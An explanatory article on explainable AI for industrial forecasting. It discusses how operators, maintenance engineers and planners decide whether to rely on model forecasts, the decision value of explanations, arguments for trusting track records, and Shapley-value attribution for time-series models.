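# Explanations of AI Forecasts in Industry: Trust, Responsibility and Human Decisions

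## AI forecasts in industry and the people who act on them

Factories, power grids and supply chains use machine-learning models to forecast equipment failures, product quality, electricity load and customer demand. An AI forecast is a model's prediction of something not yet known, such as next week's sales or whether a bearing will fail. In many workplaces, a person reads the forecast and decides what to do. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give this person the reasons for the forecast as well as the forecast itself. An explanation is any information provided with a model's output to show why the model produced it, such as a ranking of the sensors that most influenced the output or a similar case from the plant's past. The usual argument for explanations is that people who see the reasons will accept sound forecasts and reject unsound ones more often than people who see only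 the forecast.

A control room operator in a pulp mill has to decide whether to act on a forecast. The mill cooks wood chips in a vessel called a digester to dissolve lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, and the Kappa number measures how much lignin remains. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish mills. A common target there is a Kappa number of 30, and the researchers gave 27 to 32 as an example of an acceptable range. Suppose the screen shows a forecast of 34. The operator can cook the pulp harder now, or leave the settings alone and wait. According to ABB, which sells control systems to mills, undercooked pulp keeps too much lignin, while pulp cooked too long loses its physical structure.

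The difficulty is that a change to the digester takes several hours to show, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, a European research project. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such processes by their time constant, a measure of how slowly a system responds to a change in its input. In the simplest case, the measured value moves about 63% of the way to its new level in one time constant. If the time constant is two hours, a correction made at noon has had less than two thirds of its effect by two o'clock, and an operator who has overcorrected will not see it until well into the afternoon.

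Without a forecast, operators plot the related variables over up to the last eight hours and look for one that has drifted. If that fails, they search back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation and see what worked then. Zhang and colleagues found that operators search this way to learn whether Kappa will stay within the band and, if not, what adjustment will bring it back. A forecast gives them only the first answer. Operators face these questions mostly when something unusual is happening. At the Swedish pulp producer Södra Cell, automatic control now handles more of normal running, so operators step in less often but in more complex situations, according to the trade publication Nip Impressions.

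### Three kinds of user

Operators and dispatchers have the least time to act. A control room operator adjusts a process while it runs, and a power plant dispatcher forecasts energy demand and matches the plant's output to it. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasting models on energy data, sets out related jobs on the grid by task and horizon. System operators balance supply and demand from real time to a day ahead. Grid operators look for lines and transformers that are about to overload, so that they can reroute power or have plants change their output beforehand. Companies that must keep their own purchases and sales of electricity in balance act on forecasts from 15 minutes to a day ahead, and pay for the imbalance when those forecasts are wrong. The EXPLAIN Project lists disrupted production, poorer quality and financial loss as consequences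 of large forecast errors in a plant.

Maintenance engineers decide whether and when to take a machine out of service. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reactive maintenance (repair after failure), preventive maintenance (periodic repair or replacement, which wastes some good parts) and predictive maintenance, which is timed according to each machine's condition. The forecast is often an estimate of remaining useful life. If a machine will fail at cycle *T* and is now at cycle *t*, it has *T* − *t* cycles left. A simpler version predicts only whether that number is below some limit, such as 30 cycles.

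To act on a forecast that a wind turbine will fail, someone has to arrange a spare part, transport to the site and a crew, then wait for weather calm enough to work at height. Pashami and colleagues argue that the value of a predictive maintenance system depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on what people do in response. This is their opinion rather than a measured result, but the turbine example makes it plausible. A false alarm leads to a wasted trip and the replacement of a healthy part, while a missed failure causes downtime and sometimes much greater harm. Maintenance staff also don't always have time to plan. *Explainable AI* (2021), a survey, describes a refinery furnace whose combustion can become unstable and cause an explosion. The maintenance staff there need at least 30 minutes' warning.

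Demand planners decide how much to make, order or ship. They usually work to a weekly or monthly cycle, but a planner responsible for hundreds of products may have only seconds for each forecast. A forecast that is too low leads to empty shelves or an idle production line, and one that is too high ties up money in stock that may spoil or go out of date. These errors rarely endanger anyone. Many forecasts can later be compared with actual sales, so it is easier to check in planning than in the other jobs whether a person's changes to the forecast helped. Planners often have private information, which the model lacks, such as a promotion that a customer mentioned on the phone or a strike at a supplier.

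### What the models are now

Until recently, the default choice for such forecasts was a set of gradient-boosted trees, according to *t0* (2026), a technical report on a newer model. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions (was the load above 40 megawatts at this time yesterday? is today a holiday?) and ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost and LightGBM, the best-known programs for this, took top places in the 2020 M5 competition, whose entrants forecast retail sales. Some plants instead train neural networks on their own records. The Kappa forecasts in the Swedish study come from one such network, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which takes in many sensor histories together and forecasts several steps ahead.

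Pretrained time-series models, also called time-series foundation models, are large neural networks that a developer trains on a vast collection of series from unrelated fields. The network cuts each series into short patches of, for instance, 32 time steps, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and learns to fill in patches that the developer has hidden. A plant can then supply its own recent history and get a forecast without any training on its data, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Many of these models also accept covariates, which are additional inputs such as weather forecasts or holidays, and return a range of likely values along with a central one.

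These models advanced quickly in 2026. Google released TimesFM-3 on August 31. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* says the model can forecast many related series in a single pass. It has 330 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Six weeks later the French company Mistral overtook it with Timestral, a family of four models, the largest with 209 million parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reports that Timestral ranks first among pretrained models on the three main public forecasting benchmarks. It needs no graphics processor and can forecast a day ahead from three weeks of quarter-hourly readings in 140 milliseconds on an ordinary server.

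Pretrained forecasting models mostly beat tree-based models on energy data. Obermeier and colleagues tested both on 54 datasets, forecasting one to three days ahead, and measured the root mean squared error of the forecasts, divided by the average size of the quantity being forecast. The best pretrained model, Amazon's Chronos-2, had a median error of 0.472, against 0.611 for XGBoost, although XGBoost had trained on the full history of every series. Chronos-2's error was 0.038 on large aggregated loads and 0.791 on residential ones, so a grid operator and the manager of a single building get forecasts of very different quality from the same model.

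The lead is smaller or absent in other studies. For the electricity use of one university building, *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) reports slightly lower errors for TimesFM-3 than for XGBoost, but the difference is too small to rank them with confidence. That study updated XGBoost with each new day's data, whereas Obermeier and colleagues trained it only once, which may explain part of the discrepancy. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) tested how well models could identify simulated aircraft engines within 30 cycles of failure. A tiny neural network that had learned what healthy engines look like gave the higher risk score to the engine nearer failure in about 96% of comparisons. MOMENT, a pretrained model with a file ten thousand times larger, did so in 73%. Wen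 and Chen used a small version of MOMENT and did not adapt it to the engines, so the result is weak evidence about the best pretrained models of late 2026. In the same study, an older version of TimesFM had the lowest errors on building electricity.

A pretrained model may have seen a benchmark's test series during training. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) avoids this problem by using newly simulated series. Of five pretrained models, only TimesFM-3 kept its worst results against classical statistical methods within bounds, and only for horizons of up to two years of monthly data. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding fresh data, pretrained models consistently outperform classical statistical methods, but no single pretrained model is best at everything.

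Nobody can read the reasons for a forecast directly from several hundred trees or from 200 million parameters, so both tree-based and pretrained models generally need an additional method to explain their forecasts. The move to pretrained models does change what information the model and the person each have. A pretrained model draws on patterns from other people's data, which the engineers at the plant have never seen. Mistral also gives planned shutdowns and production schedules as examples of inputs that its model can take. Knowledge of this kind used to give people a good reason to overrule the model's forecast.

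### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how the person acts on the output, by following, adjusting or overriding it. The two are connected, and *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with operators at a pulp mill and a copper mine, treats trust as a condition for reliance. But either can occur without the other. An operator with four alarms on the screen may follow a forecast he distrusts because he has no time to check it, and a planner who trusts her system will still override it when she knows about a strike that the forecast doesn't account for.

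The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, rather than more trust or reliance for its own sake. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows the model | Person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance: a sound forecast, put to use | Under-reliance: the person throws away a sound forecast |
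| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the person acts on the model's error | Appropriate reliance: the person stops the error |

In a made-up example, 90 of 100 failure forecasts are right. An engineer who follows all of them makes 90 good decisions. A more sceptical colleague overrides eight of the ten wrong forecasts, but also twelve right ones. Even if every justified override leads to the right action, the colleague makes only 86 good decisions. But if over-reliance (following a wrong forecast) does ten times as much harm as under-reliance (overriding a right one), the first engineer's mistakes do 100 units of harm and the colleague's do 32. Whether it is better to be sceptical therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which differs between a furnace and a warehouse.

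Forecasts are harder to place in the table than yes-or-no answers. A forecast number is almost never exactly right, so "right" has to mean close enough to support the right action. If the model forecasts a Kappa of 31 and the result is 29, the error doesn't matter because both values lie in the band, but a result of 34 would have called for a correction. People also follow forecasts only in part, so experiments need finer measures of reliance than a count of overrides. Sometimes nobody learns which cell a decision belongs in, because acting on the forecast changes the outcome. If an engineer replaces a bearing because of a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. If an operator corrects the digester after a forecast of 34 and Kappa comes out at 30, the forecast may still have been accurate for an uncorrected digester.

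Two tendencies lead people to rely on forecasts too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to over-reliance, as when an operator raises the cooking temperature because the screen shows 34, without noticing that one of the sensors behind the forecast has been stuck since the morning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's output in favour of human judgement even when the model is more accurate, often after seeing it make a mistake. It leads to under-reliance, as when a planner remembers one badly wrong Christmas forecast and has corrected the system by hand ever since.

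### What an explanation is for

An explanation can help someone judge a single forecast before acting on it. To decide whether to respond to a forecast of 34, the pulp mill operator wants to know which readings pushed it up, whether any of them looks faulty, how uncertain the forecast is, and how similar situations turned out. The operator has little time, and the answers are no longer useful once the pulp has left the digester.

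Engineers and data scientists use explanations to improve the model or the process, and they work across many forecasts with less time pressure. In an electronics factory that took part in the EXPLAIN Project, staff suggested that unclear or incorrect explanations could help identify images the model had misread, which the developers could then add to its training data. Improving the process is harder because it requires finding the cause of a problem. Rising vibration may be strong evidence that a bearing will fail, but it is a symptom, and the cause may be a misaligned shaft about which the model has no data. The refinery staff face this difficulty after a shutdown, when they have to find out which part of the furnace went wrong.

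People may also have to account for a decision afterwards to a manager, a customer, an auditor or a court. Useful information for this includes details that an operator would hardly look at during a shift. Inspectors in the electronics case needed to know what data the model had learned from, who had labelled the data, who had built the model and when it was last updated. Anyone reviewing the decision later also needs a record of what the person saw at the time, because developers retrain models and the new version's explanation may differ from the original.

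Pashami and colleagues suggest that explanations in maintenance could help people locate a problem, judge its severity, choose a repair plan and understand the cause so that engineers can improve later designs. They also note that researchers and practitioners have not yet agreed on which types of explanation are relevant to predictive maintenance. An explanation that serves one purpose well can serve another badly. Breaking a forecast down by every sensor and time step may lead a data scientist straight to a fault in the model, but it would overwhelm an operator. A short list of three sensors suits the operator but may omit the input causing the trouble. A company's report that explanations helped its engineers debug a model is therefore not yet evidence that they help anyone in the control room decide what to do about a Kappa of 34.

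## Why a person acting on a forecast might need its reasons

The argument for giving an operator the model's reasons concerns the single forecast on the screen. It runs in four steps:

1. A model's average accuracy does not show whether this particular forecast is sound.
2. The person acting on the forecast may have private information about the case.
3. Only the model's reasons show whether the forecast already takes this information into account, or whether it rests on something the person knows to be false.
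4. So a person who has to decide whether to follow the forecast needs the reasons as well as the number.

Suppose the forecast in the pulp mill is again a Kappa number of 34, and nine in ten of the model's past forecasts were close enough to act on. The operator knows that the mill switched an hour ago to wood that cooks more slowly, but can't tell from the number alone whether the model has allowed for this. If the model has no data about the wood, Kappa will probably end up above 34 and the operator should make a stronger correction. If the model has already allowed for the new wood, a stronger correction would count its effect twice. The operator would also need to know how the forecast was made if a temperature sensor had been reading too low since the morning. A forecast of 34 that relies heavily on this sensor is worth little, while one that hardly uses it is as good as ever.

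The word "only" makes the third step too strong. A list of the model's inputs can show that it has no data about the wood, and an engineer can rerun the forecast without the suspect sensor. Many models also give a range or a probability with each forecast, which can help people tell doubtful forecasts from safe ones without any reasons. The argument therefore applies to a narrower set of cases, where the person knows something relevant, the model has data on it, and nobody can tell from the number how much that data affected the forecast. These cases will become more common as models are given more of the information that only people used to have.

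### What engineers and maintenance planners ask for

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, puts the argument more bluntly in *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. If a system does something that nobody can explain, he says, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. Ashcraft was talking about AI advisers, which recommend changes to a running process, but the same problem arises with any forecast that calls for action.

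Ashcraft gives the example of a unit that has run well for months and suddenly underperforms. A heat exchanger may be restricting production, an instrument may be starting to plug, or the quality of the feed may have shifted. If the operator makes a change without investigating, the consequences downstream depend on the cause, so a recommendation that suits one cause can be wrong for another.

Dow had mixed results when it tested an adviser from the software company AspenTech on a couple of applications. Its specialists felt that the answers added little to what their existing displays already showed. Ashcraft expects advisers to be most useful to operators and newer engineers, since experienced engineers often reach the same conclusions faster on their own. This complicates the argument from private information, because the people who would gain most from the system's reasons also know the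 least that could contradict them.

Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told the magazine about two operators working on the same type of unit. Both plants used advanced process control, software that continually adjusts a plant's settings using a model of the process. When a belt broke on a fan-driven cooler, the first operator realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. The operator manually adjusted the model to keep the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator, faced with a cut in the feed rate, could say only that the software had done it. The first operator had the advantage of knowing both that the belt had broken and how the software would react. An explanation is supposed to supply the second piece of knowledge, which this operator had from experience.

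Maintenance planners in mining have asked for explanations too. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, gave nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines a prototype of planning software and a fictitious fleet of 17 vehicles and drills. In one scenario, the software forecast how many engine-hours each machine had left before it would need servicing, and suggested which machines to bring in. The experts then ranked four ways of presenting such a forecast:

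- the number of hours alone
- the number with a confidence score
- both of these with a suggested action in plain English
- all of this with a graph of the likely remaining life and a timeline

Six of the nine experts ranked the version with the graph first, and the number alone came last overall. The researchers concluded that the experts were willing to rely on forecasts that came with suitable explanations.

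But none of the four displays explained why a machine was wearing out. They showed how certain the forecast was and what to do about it, so the ranking is better evidence that people wanted information about uncertainty than that they wanted reasons. The researchers had also written the forecasts in advance, and seven of the nine experts followed the suggestions without questioning them. One participant wanted to test the system thoroughly before trusting it, and so was asking for a track record. The study and the Dow interview are good evidence of what practitioners want, but neither measured whether explanations improved anyone's decisions.

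### What an explanation is worth to a decision

An invented example shows when an explanation would improve a decision, and by how much. A factory has to decide whether to stop a machine after an alarm. Stopping it costs 20,000 euros and always prevents the failure, while a failure costs 200,000 euros. If the chance of failure is *p*, carrying on costs 200,000 × *p* euros on average, so stopping the machine is cheaper when *p* is above 10%.

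Thirty of the last 100 alarms were true. An engineer who sees only the alarm has to treat each one as a 30% chance of failure, which is well above the threshold for stopping. Stopping for all 100 costs 2.0 million euros, while ignoring them all would cost 6.0 million.

Now suppose that each alarm comes with an explanation showing which sensor did most to trigger it. Half of the alarms depend mainly on a vibration sensor that the engineer knows is loose. The engineer ignores these 50 and stops only for the other 50. Whether this is wise depends on how many of the 30 true alarms are in each group.

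| | True alarms among the 50 that do not depend on the loose sensor | True alarms among the 50 that do | Cost of stopping for all 100 | Cost of stopping only for the first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good split** | 29 (58%) | 1 (2%) | 2.0 million | 1.2 million |
| **Poor split** | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |

With the good split, 50 stops cost 1.0 million euros and the one missed failure costs 0.2 million, which is 800,000 less than the total cost without explanations. A perfect forecaster would stop only for the 30 true alarms and spend 600,000, so the most any explanation could save is 1.4 million. With the poor split, the same policy misses ten failures and costs a million more than having no explanations. The engineer breaks even if five of the 50 ignored alarms (10%) are true.

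Even in the poor split, the explanations are informative, because an alarm that depends on the loose sensor is only half as likely to be true as one that does not. But alarms in both groups are more than 10% likely to be true, so the right action is still to stop the machine every time. An explanation that moves no alarm across that threshold cannot improve this decision, however accurate it is, though it might help someone fix the sensor or improve the model.

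The same explanations could save money in another factory where stopping cost 50,000 euros. The threshold there would be 25%, which falls between the poor split's two groups at 40% and 20%. Stopping for every alarm would cost 5.0 million euros, while stopping only for the 40% group would cost 4.5 million.

If the model gave an accurate probability with each alarm, the engineer could sort the alarms by that number without needing reasons or looking at the sensors. Reasons help when the engineer has information that the model lacks, such as that a fitter left a sensor loose. The model would keep giving high probabilities to alarms from that sensor until someone corrected for the fault.

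### Why extra information can harm a real person but not an ideal one

In the poor split, the engineer did worse with explanations than without them. An ideal reasoner never would. Decision theorists use this term for someone who knows how often each signal goes with each outcome, updates their beliefs correctly and then picks the action with the best expected result. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write the best result such a reasoner can expect from a signal *V* as

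*R(V)* = E[ max over actions *a* of E( *u(a, s)* | *V* ) ]

Here *s* is the true state of the world, such as whether the machine will fail, and *u(a, s)* is how well action *a* turns out in that state. The inner expectation is the average result of an action given the signal. The reasoner picks the action with the highest average, and the outer expectation averages that result over all possible signals. The value of the signal is *R(V)* minus the best result available without it. This can't be negative, because the reasoner can always ignore the signal. In the poor split, an ideal reasoner would know that the second group still fails 20% of the time, stop for all 100 alarms and pay 2.0 million, so the explanations would be worth zero.

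Most explanations are computed from the model's inputs and output. Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from such an explanation, since they could work out everything in it themselves. Offering one therefore assumes that the user is not an ideal reasoner. People may extract less from the data than it contains, or they may form the right belief and still choose badly. An explanation can help with the first problem by making the relevant evidence easier to find. For example, it could help an operator who has access to every sensor trend in the plant but only ten minutes to look through them.

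The engineer with the alarms, by contrast, has seen only the alarm and not the sensor readings behind it. The explanation gives that engineer new facts about the inputs, so it could be valuable even to an ideal reasoner. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines information as valuable to the extent that a decision-maker could in theory use it to do better, but people often don't use it that way, so the explanation's value is only potential.

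One way they fail is by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that bearings of some type usually last 1,000 hours, give or take 100. A vibration reading suggests that this one will last 800, and such readings are also off by about 100. The engineer should weight the two equally and expect 900. The model uses the same reading and also predicts 800. If the engineer treats this as independent confirmation, they average 1,000, 800 and 800, and expect 867. The right answer is still 900, because the model added no new evidence. Over many bearings, this habit raises the engineer's average squared error by about 11%.

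Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and build a general theory around it. For squared error and similar measures of loss, they prove that

benefit of the AI to the person = value of the AI's new information − penalty for using it badly

In the bearing example, the new information has no value and the penalty is positive, so the engineer would do better without the model. In the theory, the effect of seeing the AI's output depends mainly on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When overlap is low, even someone who double-counts benefits from seeing the output. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and only a strong enough one helps. When overlap is high, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone.

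This makes the third step of the argument precise. A person can combine a forecast correctly with their own knowledge only if they have some idea of how much the two overlap, which the forecast alone doesn't show. An explanation might show it. If the explanation names the vibration sensor, a careful engineer will realise that the model has no separate evidence, but a less careful one may feel reassured that the model used the same evidence. Amin and colleagues analyse the AI's output without explanations, so their theory shows why the overlap matters but not which of these reactions is more common.

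### The case for relying on a tested record

People rely on many things they can't explain if those things have worked often enough. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes it before disputing it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. The treatment's effectiveness matters most to the patient. London concluded that using a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and he called a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of some benefit in return.

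Plausible reasons have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory about breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On this view, an engineer should ask how a failure model has performed on the last few hundred machines and be wary of a convincing explanation of its forecast for the current one.

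Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view of medical AI. They apply a theory called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had earlier set out for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish this:

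- comparison of its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- its history of success and failure in use
- the judgement of experts

With enough such evidence, a hospital could trust an opaque system's chemotherapy dose without being able to follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem, because the explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second algorithm that the user understands no better. A heat map or a decision tree may convince users that they understand the model without giving them grounds to believe it. If they trust the second algorithm because it has a good record, they could have trusted the first for the same reason.

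*Against Interpretability* (2020) criticizes the demand for interpretability, arguing that words like this have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. This is a fair criticism of many calls for explainable AI. It applies less to an operator who wants to know whether a particular sensor pushed the forecast above 32, because that question has a clear meaning.

The most practical objection is that the person may be a worse judge than the model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the engineer 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the model will be right in 27 of those. If the engineer overrides the model every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Reasons could make this worse by giving the engineer something to object to in correct forecasts.

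Evidence from other fields suggests that the worry is realistic. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged videos of faces, first alone and then with an AI's predictions. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, and people's own judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions captured only 30%, less than half of what the predictions contained. *ComplLLM* (2026), a paper on using language models to find evidence that decision-makers have missed, cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. In Amin and colleagues' theory, the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

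These numbers don't apply directly to a control room, because an experienced operator may have more private information than someone judging videos of strangers. Still, given these results, anyone who wants a person to decide whether to act on a good model's forecasts needs some reason to think that person can tell which ones to reject.

### Changed conditions, rare events and faulty inputs

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a model can be accurate without improving the decisions people make with it. It does no good if doctors ignore it, and people are more likely to reject algorithms that seem opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better results for patients. The same would hold in a plant where operators switch off whatever they can't explain. But this argument for giving reasons depends on how people happen to behave. If training or a few months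 of good results would persuade the operators to use the more accurate model, it would be the better choice again.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker in an industrial plant than in a hospital. Nobody knew enough biology to check a proposed explanation of how aspirin worked, but engineers understand quite well how a heat exchanger fouls or a bearing wears, so they can check a model's reasons against that knowledge.

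An explanation can be useful without being perfect, which is one reply to the claim that explanations only move the problem. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of an opaque system can improve users' working understanding of it and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The operator with the bad temperature sensor needs only a rough idea of whether the sensor mattered much to the forecast. But a rough idea can be wrong, so this defence depends on how good the approximation is.

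Three situations pose more serious problems for relying on a track record. One is a change in conditions, because a record is evidence only about circumstances similar to those it covers. Durán and Jongsma accept this, noting that the cancer-treatment system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may stop a model from generalising to new settings or hinder joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Conditions in a plant change when it switches suppliers, replaces pumps or introduces new products, and a pretrained model starts with no local record.

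Staff can often detect such changes without explanations by tracking the model's errors. In the pulp mill, this might take a shift or two, since the true Kappa number is available within hours. For bearings that fail once in several years, it would take far too long. An engineer who knows that the plant has just switched to a heavier lubricant might then learn more from seeing that the forecast relies on oil temperature than from tracking errors.

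A model's record on rare events is too short to prove much, and the failures that matter most tend to have the shortest records. If a model has caught all ten furnace failures in a plant's history, its true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

When failures are rare, it is also more important to know whether two warnings are independent. Amin and colleagues give a medical example that applies equally well to machines. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is about to fail, and an alarm goes off for 70% of failing machines and 1% of healthy ones. After a single alarm, the chance of failure is only 6.5%, because there are so many more healthy machines. This is below the 10% threshold in the factory example, so the machine should keep running. If a technician independently notices an equally reliable warning sign, the chance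 of failure rises to 83.1%, and the factory should stop the machine at once. But if the technician was looking at the same vibration reading as the model, the chance may still be close to 6.5%. Stopping would then cost 20,000 euros to avoid an expected loss of about 13,000. An explanation that names the model's main inputs would help staff tell these two cases apart. However, staff who have hardly ever seen a real failure also have little experience of what the explanation of a true alarm looks like.

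The need for reasons is clearest when a model's inputs are faulty. A model's record averages over days when the instruments worked and days when they did not, so even an excellent record may be no guide to today's forecast if the operator knows that an instrument is plugging. To judge the forecast, the operator only needs to know one fact that the model lacks and find out whether the forecast depends on it, even if the model is the better forecaster.

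Recomputing the forecast without the suspect sensor may answer that question better than ranking the inputs. If the Kappa forecast drops from 34 to 30, the operator has good reason to leave the digester alone until someone checks the sensor. If it stays at 34, the fault probably doesn't matter, and the operator should act on the forecast.

Durán and Jongsma point out that being justified in believing a result does not settle what to do about it. This is true whether the justification comes from an explanation or a track record. When an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, some doctors will put safety first by giving antibiotics immediately, and others will do so by waiting for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects. A maintenance manager with a sound forecast, good reasons for it and an urgent order to finish faces a similar choice and will be held responsible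 for the decision.

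## How an explanation of a forecast is produced

Some forecasting models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to see how they calculate a forecast. Opaque models need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has given its output. Either way, an explanation covers only one question about the forecast. The comparison below shows the main kinds of explanation for an operator who sees a forecast Kappa number of 34.

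| What the operator sees | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature attribution**: each input's share of the forecast | How far did each input move the forecast from a reference value? | What should I change? |
| **Components** of an additive model | Which parts add up to the forecast? | Why is each part that size? |
| **Weights** on inputs and past hours | Which inputs did the model weight most? | Did they push the forecast up or down? |
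| **Counterfactual**: different inputs and the new forecast | What would have given a forecast inside the band? | Would the real digester respond that way? |
| **Simulator run** | What should happen if I change a setting? | Why did the model forecast 34? |
| **Similar past case** | What happened last time? | Did the model use that case? |
| **Text** from a language model | Whatever the calculation behind it answers | Is there a calculation behind it? |
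| **Uncertainty interval** | How far off might the forecast be? | Why 34? |

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players.

Suppose the average load on a grid is 400 MW. A model forecasts 460 MW for tomorrow given only the temperature, 420 MW given only the type of day (working day or weekend), and 500 MW given both. The two inputs together account for the extra 100 MW, but their shares depend on which is added first. If temperature is first, it adds 60 MW and the day type adds another 40. If the day type is first, it adds 20 MW and temperature adds another 80. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so temperature gets 70 MW and day type gets 30.

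For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast from those inputs alone. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions are ½, so temperature's contribution is ½ × (460 − 400) + ½ × (500 − 420) = 70. The contributions always add up to the difference between the forecast and the reference value, here 100 MW. The user usually sees them as bars, with positive ones on one side and negative ones on the other.

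If an engineer reruns the forecast without the temperature, it drops from 500 to 420 MW. The change is 80 MW rather than 70 because rerunning counts only the order in which temperature comes last. The 80 MW figure is more useful to someone who suspects that the temperature sensor is faulty.

The two methods differ more when inputs duplicate each other. If two thermometers give the same reading and the model needs only one, withholding just one doesn't change the forecast, so neither seems to matter. Shapley values give each about 33 MW of credit. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) also found in *TempShap* that removing one input at a time gives too little credit to inputs that can replace each other.

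The formula requires forecasts from incomplete inputs, but most models can't run with an input missing. Software therefore usually fills the gap with values from past data and averages the resulting forecasts. This is slow and can create unrealistic combinations, such as a July date with a January temperature. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package, describes a version that fills the gap with values consistent with the remaining inputs. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network with parts of its input hidden, so it could forecast from the rest. Explaining a week-long load forecast took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard Shapley program on a similar network.

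### Inputs with a history

For a variable such as temperature, a time-series model receives a value for every past hour, and each of these lagged values could count as a separate input. A day-ahead forecast also contains 24 hourly numbers, each with its own set of Shapley values.

Pretrained models make part of this easier because they already accept histories of different lengths and different sets of covariates, so software can withhold an input and run the model again. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain Chronos-2's day-ahead forecasts of the load on a German transmission grid. The model took up to 8,192 past hourly loads as input, too many to treat separately, so the researchers put them into four groups: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and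 everything earlier. Temperature, sunshine and holidays formed three more groups. Seven groups have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each explanation took 128 runs of the model, or about five seconds. TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model, needed six minutes.

The holiday input lowered the forecast for 1 May 2025, a public holiday. A dispatcher who was about to lower that forecast by hand because of the holiday could see from the explanation that the model had already done so. The holiday input raised the forecast for 2 May, while the low load on 1 May lowered it. The input had helped the model to treat the low load as temporary.

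Past load made up 89% of the contributions to Chronos-2's forecasts over the whole year, and the three covariates made up 11%. These percentages depend on the reference value, which was the average load over the previous 48 weeks. The usual nightly dip in demand therefore counts as a contribution, mostly from past load. A dispatcher can learn from this explanation why each hour differs from the long-run average, but not why tomorrow's load will be higher than today's.

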